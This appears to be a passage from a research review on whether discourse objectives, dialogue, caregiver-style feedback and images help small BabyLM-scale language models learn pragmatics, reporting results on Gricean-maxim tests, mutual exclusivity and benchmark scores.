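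The limits of discourse objectives help to explain why most large models now learn from word prediction alone. A yes-or-no question about two stretches of text gives the model one answer to learn from per input, whereas masked language modelling gives it dozens of hidden words. The question also teaches little more once the model is nearly always right. CONPONO's questions are harder, but each requires the network to process many candidates. Left-to-right models already get similar practice whenever they predict the start of a new sentence, without specially constructed pairs of texts.

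Sentence-level objectives remain useful when the task is about the structure of a text. *Improving Long Document Topic Segmentation Models With Enhanced Coherence Modeling* (2023) describes a system that divides long documents by topic. The system is trained partly to distinguish neighbouring sentences on one topic from sentences that share a topic but are not neighbours, which is close to the segmentation task itself.

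## Richer training data: dialogue, feedback and images

Sentence-level objectives leave a model's training data unchanged. Another proposal is to train the model on different kinds of text, or to add feedback or images. Children learn what people mean by talking with them, noticing whether they have been understood, and seeing what is being talked about. Books and web pages offer little of this, and Bender and Koller argue that text alone does not reveal communicative intent at all. If that is the problem, a model trained with conversation, feedback or images should become better at pragmatics than one trained on the same amount of plain text.

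### Why BabyLM suits the question

Comparing large assistants can't settle the matter, because their developers change the data, the amount of text and the post-training at once. The BabyLM challenge caps the amount of text at 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and since 2025 it has also limited training to about ten passes through that amount. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, estimate that a child hears between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13, so the larger limit is at the low end of that range.

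The organisers also supply a collection of text, which entrants can replace. In the 2025 version that Charpentier and colleagues describe, about 29 million of the 100 million words are speech to young children, from the CHILDES archive of transcripts. Another 20 million are film subtitles and 9 million are other recorded conversations. The rest is mostly children's stories and simplified Wikipedia articles. More than half of the collection is therefore already dialogue, whereas BERT learned from books and encyclopedia articles.

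The official tests for 2026, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), cover grammar, world knowledge, properties of objects, entity tracking, several language tasks for which models are fine-tuned, reading times and the order in which children learn words. None is dedicated to implicature or Grice's maxims, so researchers interested in pragmatics have had to use their own.

### Answers that keep or break a maxim

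Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, adapted a test that the psychologist Luca Surian and others had designed for children. A puppet asks a question, two other puppets answer, and the child says which of them gave the silly answer. The test splits Grice's maxim of quantity in two, leaves out manner, and adds politeness, which Grice mentioned but did not count among his maxims. These examples, slightly shortened, come from the original test:

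| Maxim | Question | Keeps it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | How do you prefer your tea? | With milk | In a cup |
| Avoid redundancy | Who is your best friend? | John, who goes to my school | Peter, who wears clothes |
| Be truthful | Where do you live? | In London | On the moon |
| Be relevant | What games do you know? | Football | I know your name |
| Be polite | Do you like my dress? | It's pretty | I hate it |

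Askari and colleagues started from the 25 original items, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and corrected the results by hand to reach 2,250. A model is right if it gives the cooperative answer a higher probability per token, so guessing scores 50%. They tested two masked models, RoBERTa and LTG-BERT, and two left-to-right ones, GPT-2 and Baby Llama. They also tested OLMo-1B, a left-to-right model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The scores are percentages:

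| Model | Words | Informative | Not redundant | Truthful | Relevant | Polite | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 10 million | 33 | 36 | 64 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| LTG-BERT | 10 million | 45 | 45 | 76 | 58 | 46 | 54 |
| Baby Llama | 10 million | 56 | 49 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 59 | 59 | 61 | 66 | 80 | 65 |
| RoBERTa | 100 million | 51 | 47 | 67 | 68 | 59 | 58 |
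| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 64 | 57 | 79 | 74 | 52 | 65 |
| Baby Llama | 100 million | 55 | 64 | 75 | 67 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 60 | 68 | 76 | 72 | 76 | 70 |
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion tokens | 76 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 67 | 79 |
| Children | – | 58 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 86 |

Training on ten times as much text raised every model's overall score, and the average gain was largest on the two maxims of quantity. OLMo-1B, trained on 30,000 times as much text as the GPT-2 model with the larger training set, scored only nine points higher, although the two models also differ in size and design.

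The left-to-right models did better overall with both amounts of text, which is some of the more direct evidence against masking on a pragmatic test. But with 100 million words, nearly all of the gap between GPT-2 and LTG-BERT comes from politeness. On the other four maxims, GPT-2 averages 69% and LTG-BERT 68.5%, and LTG-BERT is ahead on three of them. Askari and colleagues point out that the scoring may also favour left-to-right models. A left-to-right model scores an answer as a continuation of the question, whereas a masked model scores each word with most of the answer already visible.

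RoBERTa's 33% on informativeness is well below chance, so the model was biased towards the unhelpful answers. Askari and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "in a cup" may be common in the training text. A similar bias could raise a model's score on other questions. "Pretty" may be a more likely reply than "hate" whatever the question, and "football" is related to "games" by topic alone. Comparing the two answers with the question removed would show how much of each score comes from such biases.

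The test also does not cover implicature. A model has to assign a lower probability to the uncooperative answer, but it does not have to infer what someone might convey by giving it. In Grice's example, the reader of the teacher's letter has to recognise that the letter is uncooperative and also infer what the teacher means by it.

The comparison with children rests on only eight of them, aged about six or seven, who heard the 25 original items and not the 2,250 new ones. The children did much better overall, but the gap varied with the maxim. On informativeness they scored 58%, the same as the average of the four models trained on 100 million words. They were far ahead on relevance and politeness. Politeness, the most social of the five maxims, was also OLMo-1B's weakest, so more text alone had apparently done little to improve performance on it.

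### Training only on conversations

If conversation teaches children to answer cooperatively, a model might learn more from dialogue than from stories and encyclopedias. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a left-to-right model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of CHILDES transcripts. Most BabyLM entrants split such transcripts into separate sentences. Padovani and colleagues kept three consecutive turns together, with speaker labels, so that the model could learn how each turn responds to the one before.

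To test it, they paired something a caregiver had said with the child's real reply and with a reply from elsewhere in the transcripts. The two replies had the same number of words, and the researchers removed pairs in which the real reply repeated the caregiver, so that repetition alone couldn't decide the choice. The model chose the real reply 64.3% of the time. The organisers' baseline for the interaction track, a model trained on the full BabyLM text, chose it 58.1% of the time.

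The dialogue model's advantage is small, and the model did much worse on grammar, scoring 56% on the BLiMP test compared with the baseline's 72%. Part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the layout of the transcripts. As in next-sentence prediction, a model can often rule out the wrong candidate by topic alone. Many real replies from children, such as "yeah", would also fit after almost anything, which limits how well anyone could do.

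Padovani and colleagues then tried two ways of making the model more communicative. The first, direct preference optimisation, trained it to prefer the child's real reply to a random one. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reply and receives a score. They tried four kinds of score. Two measured how similar the reply was, in wording or in meaning, to one written by a larger Llama model. The third was a rating from 0 to 5 by an OLMo model, and the fourth depended on the probability the Llama model assigned to the reply.

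| Model | Choosing the real reply | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 58.1 | 72.2 | 51.9 |
| Dialogue only | 64.3 | 56.1 | 50.2 |
| With preferences for real replies | 68.4 | 55.6 | 50.1 |
| With preferences for Llama's replies | 64.9 | 55.5 | 50.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 60.6–63.7 | 55.1–56.4 | 49.6–50.8 |

Preference training on real replies worked because the 18,000 training pairs had the same form as the test pairs. The gain therefore shows that the model could learn this task, not that it had become better at conversation in general. Replacing the children's preferred replies with Llama's removed most of the benefit, probably because the rejected replies still came from children, so the model could tell the two apart by style without considering what the caregiver had said. When both replies came from children, they differed only in how well they fit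 the caregiver's words.

Reinforcement learning gave the model a less direct signal. Many replies to a caregiver are reasonable, but two of the scores rewarded similarity to a single reply from Llama, which could penalise a good answer for being different. OLMo rarely gave a 0 or a 5, so its ratings distinguished poorly between replies. The average rating also began to fall partway through training, and Padovani and colleagues did not search extensively for good training settings. Their results are stronger evidence against these particular rewards than against learning from conversation.

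Other work on the choice of training text has had mixed results. In the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), Poh, Tombolini and Barak report that they added artificial questions to ordinary text to make it more like speech to children. Scores on question-related measures rose, but overall performance fell because the added questions made the sentence structures less varied. In the same volume, Velasco and Roque compare ordinary texts with simplified versions. The simpler texts helped with linguistic knowledge, while the more complex ones were better for world knowledge and entity tracking. Speech to children may therefore be a poor source of some of what a model needs to follow a longer text.

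*Baby Scale* (2026) provides some support for the value of interaction. Its models were trained on transcripts from individual children aged 6 to 36 months, and their performance varied a good deal from child to child. Apart from the amount of text, performance was most closely associated with a combination of statistical features of the language and features of the interaction. This is only a correlation, and the child data were less useful than synthetic text for learning word meaning and world knowledge.

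### New words and what they refer to

When a child sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "Look at the dax!", the child usually takes "dax" to mean the unfamiliar object. Psychologists call this bias mutual exclusivity. It resembles an implicature, since a speaker who meant the dog could have said "dog". In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models can acquire the bias from about 4 million words of speech to children. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, then trained 45 small left-to-right models, with 3 to 34 million parameters, for 5, 10 or 20 passes through the text.

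The main test used familiar words in texts such as "There is a cup and a book. That is a cup. This is a", where the model predicts the next word. If the model keeps the two objects apart, naming the cup should make "cup" less likely as the next word and "book" more likely. Instead, across all combinations of model size and training time, naming the cup made "cup" more likely in 85% to 100% of cases, and its probability rose on average by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4.

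The models had learned patterns that are common in the transcripts. Caregivers repeat themselves ("That's a ball. See the ball?"), and the nine nouns in the test had, on average, a 36% chance of appearing again within three sentences. Sentences that mention two of those nouns made up only 0.06% of the text. A model that gives repeated nouns a high probability therefore predicts such speech well, although it predicts wrongly when someone is distinguishing two objects.

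A second test used made-up words and counted the models as successful if they preferred a made-up word to the familiar one. They did so in 2.7 of 8 items on average when the text mentioned both a familiar and an unfamiliar thing. As a check, the test also included text that mentioned only the unfamiliar thing, so there was no familiar thing to rule out. The models still preferred a made-up word in 6 of 8 items. Their apparent inference was an effect of similarity among the made-up words. The same kind of check would be useful for other claims about pragmatics.

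Cacioli also tested BabyBERTa, a masked model trained on speech to children. The preceding sentences had no effect on its predictions. BabyBERTa was trained on one sentence at a time, so it could not have learned to relate sentences under any training objective. Cacioli attributes the failure to this rather than to masking.

The tendency to repeat was weaker in the models that predicted text better. Cacioli extended the trend and found no sign that it would reverse at a realistic level of accuracy. This is a long extrapolation, because the models had at most 34 million parameters and were trained on a single kind of text. The result shows that a small model does not learn the bias from adults' speech to children, but it does not show what a larger model could learn from more varied text.

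### Learning from a teacher's feedback

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added an interaction track, in which a larger model could teach the entrant's model. The teacher could score the student's writing, correct it or produce new text in response, but could not reveal its word probabilities or internal states. The student could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million.

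The winning entry, by Mayer Martins and colleagues, trained a model using feedback on its stories. They first trained a small GPT-2 with ten passes over 90 million words. The model then wrote more than 330,000 continuations of one fairy-tale opening, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring stories more likely, with a bonus for length and a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

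The students' stories became longer and scored higher. A model trained on 90 million words and then given feedback outperformed one trained on 500 million words, counting repeats, without feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues therefore equate one million words of interactive learning with 410 million words of ordinary training. The comparison favours feedback because the Llama model that scored the stories had also supplied the rewards, so the student may have learned to write what that model scores highly. It also doesn't count the student's own stories, which could have totalled up to 33 million tokens, or the text Llama was trained on.

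Feedback had little effect on scores in the official tests. Accuracy on entity tracking rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, which Mayer Martins and colleagues connect with the need to keep track of characters in a coherent story. This version of the test still included empty boxes, and small changes in training could change its scores a lot. In Padovani and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning changed the same model's score from 30.7% to between 16.2% and 36.0%, depending on the reward.

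The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, a point below a plain GPT-2 trained entirely on corpus text and well below the best GPT-BERT baselines. It beat the plain GPT-2 by 20.8 to 17.1 on measures of resemblance to human readers and learners. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora". They also describe a project by Suchir Salhan and others that used recorded telephone conversations and a teacher model to make small models better at dialogue. The models' output became more grammatical and cohesive, which is closer to a gain in discourse than anything in the official scores.

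Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, based the reward on whether communication succeeded rather than on a teacher's score. A small T5 model, the speaker, reads a passage and writes a summary. Another T5, the listener, sees only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is higher the closer the answer is to the correct one. Since the speaker could succeed by copying the passage, the researchers also penalised long summaries or ones to which the listener assigned low probability. The speaker thus has to be informative while avoiding these penalties, much like the Gricean speakers in Merrill and colleagues' theorem.

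The penalty for length produced telegraphic summaries without words such as "the" and "of", and made the speaker worse at judging grammar. The penalty for improbable wording avoided this, but no version improved the model's grammar. Stöpler and colleagues did not test whether the speaker got better at pragmatics, the skill the reward should most directly improve. The game also leaves out an important part of real conversation, because the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to find out.

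Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, based their rewards on how real caregivers respond to children. They trained separate reward models to predict whether a caregiver would:

- show understanding or ask for clarification ("what?")
- reuse the child's sentence structure
- stay on the child's topic
- respond warmly.

They then used each of these to fine-tune small left-to-right models pretrained on up to 10 million words. None reliably improved the models' choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For models pretrained on 10 million words, rewarding reused structure made their generated sentences 6 percentage points more likely to be grammatical, and rewarding the avoidance of clarification requests made them 3 points more likely. Rewarding replies on the same topic made them 6 points less likely, possibly because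 caregivers often rephrase a child's faulty sentence while keeping its meaning, so faulty sentences earned high rewards.

That last result matters for pragmatics because staying on topic is the response most closely tied to what the child meant. Rewarding it led models to use more content words but made their grammar worse. On a grammar benchmark, such feedback would look harmful even if it taught the models something about communication. Liu and colleagues measured grammar, vocabulary and length, but not whether the output suited a listener.

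### Learning from images

Until 2025, BabyLM also had a multimodal track. Its standard dataset replaced half of the text with 50 million words of captions and descriptions, together with 2.9 million images. No entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024. The only entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, while the two baselines scored 54.7 and 55.8, about the same as the text-only GPT-2. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the multimodal and interaction tracks would be merged into the text tracks. The organisers said that there had been few entries and that interaction entries had not outperformed those in the main text track.

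Captions also have a drawback, since each one takes the place of other text. In the workshop proceedings, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil report that their image-and-text models beat earlier BabyLM baselines but did worse than text-only models on grammar. Averaging the parameters of the two kinds of model narrowed this gap. Ganescu and colleagues built a model that adjusts how much it uses the image for each word. Without being explicitly trained to do so, it used images mainly for content words and text for function words, which include most connectives.

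*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) adds information from images to a language model without using captions or changing the training text. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, which are normally random at the start. For tokens in words that label parts of pictures, Bylinina replaced the random numbers with an average of what an image-recognition model computes from those parts, then trained a masked model on 10 million words of text in the usual way. Bylinina repeated this for all nine combinations of three image models and three vocabulary sizes to check whether any gain was consistent.

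Knowledge of the properties of objects improved in all nine, by an average of 1.3 points. On a test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", the version that Bylinina trained three times gained 2 to 3 points each time. BLiMP did not improve consistently. The parts of EWoK show where images helped and where they did not:

| EWoK topic | Average change in points | Versions that improved |
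|---|---|---|
| Number | +6.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Quantitative properties | +3.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Social relations | +0.3 | 5 of 9 |
| Social interactions | −0.8 | 3 of 9 |
| Social properties | −1.4 | 2 of 9 |

Training on images improved the model's knowledge of what things look like and how many there are, but did not measurably improve its knowledge of how people interact. The model also predicted masked function words better, by 0.08 nats on average, although this did not show up in any benchmark score. These words included "the", "every" and "three", which appear in captions. The images provided little information about discourse terms, so the gain probably does not extend to words such as "however".

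On the 2026 competition's leaderboard for 10 million words, as it stood on 19 July 2026, Bylinina's text-only model scored 37.9 and the version with images scored 39.6. Another version, with generated pictures for more words, scored 40.6 and ranked fifth, ahead of the strongest official baselines. Much of the rise came from a measure of the order in which models learn words. Adding generated pictures to the real ones did not improve results on the targeted tests of object properties.

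None of these image experiments tested implicature. The closest result to a pragmatic gain is the mutual exclusivity bias. Cacioli reports that other researchers have found it in models that learn from spoken words paired with images, and that it was stronger in models that started with more visual knowledge. Those models differ from Cacioli's text-only ones in many ways besides the images, and even leading vision-language models show the bias only weakly. The pictures in BabyLM may also be poorly suited to teaching pragmatics, because a caption describes what is in the picture, whereas someone who says "It's cold in here" beside an open window wants the listener to do something about it.
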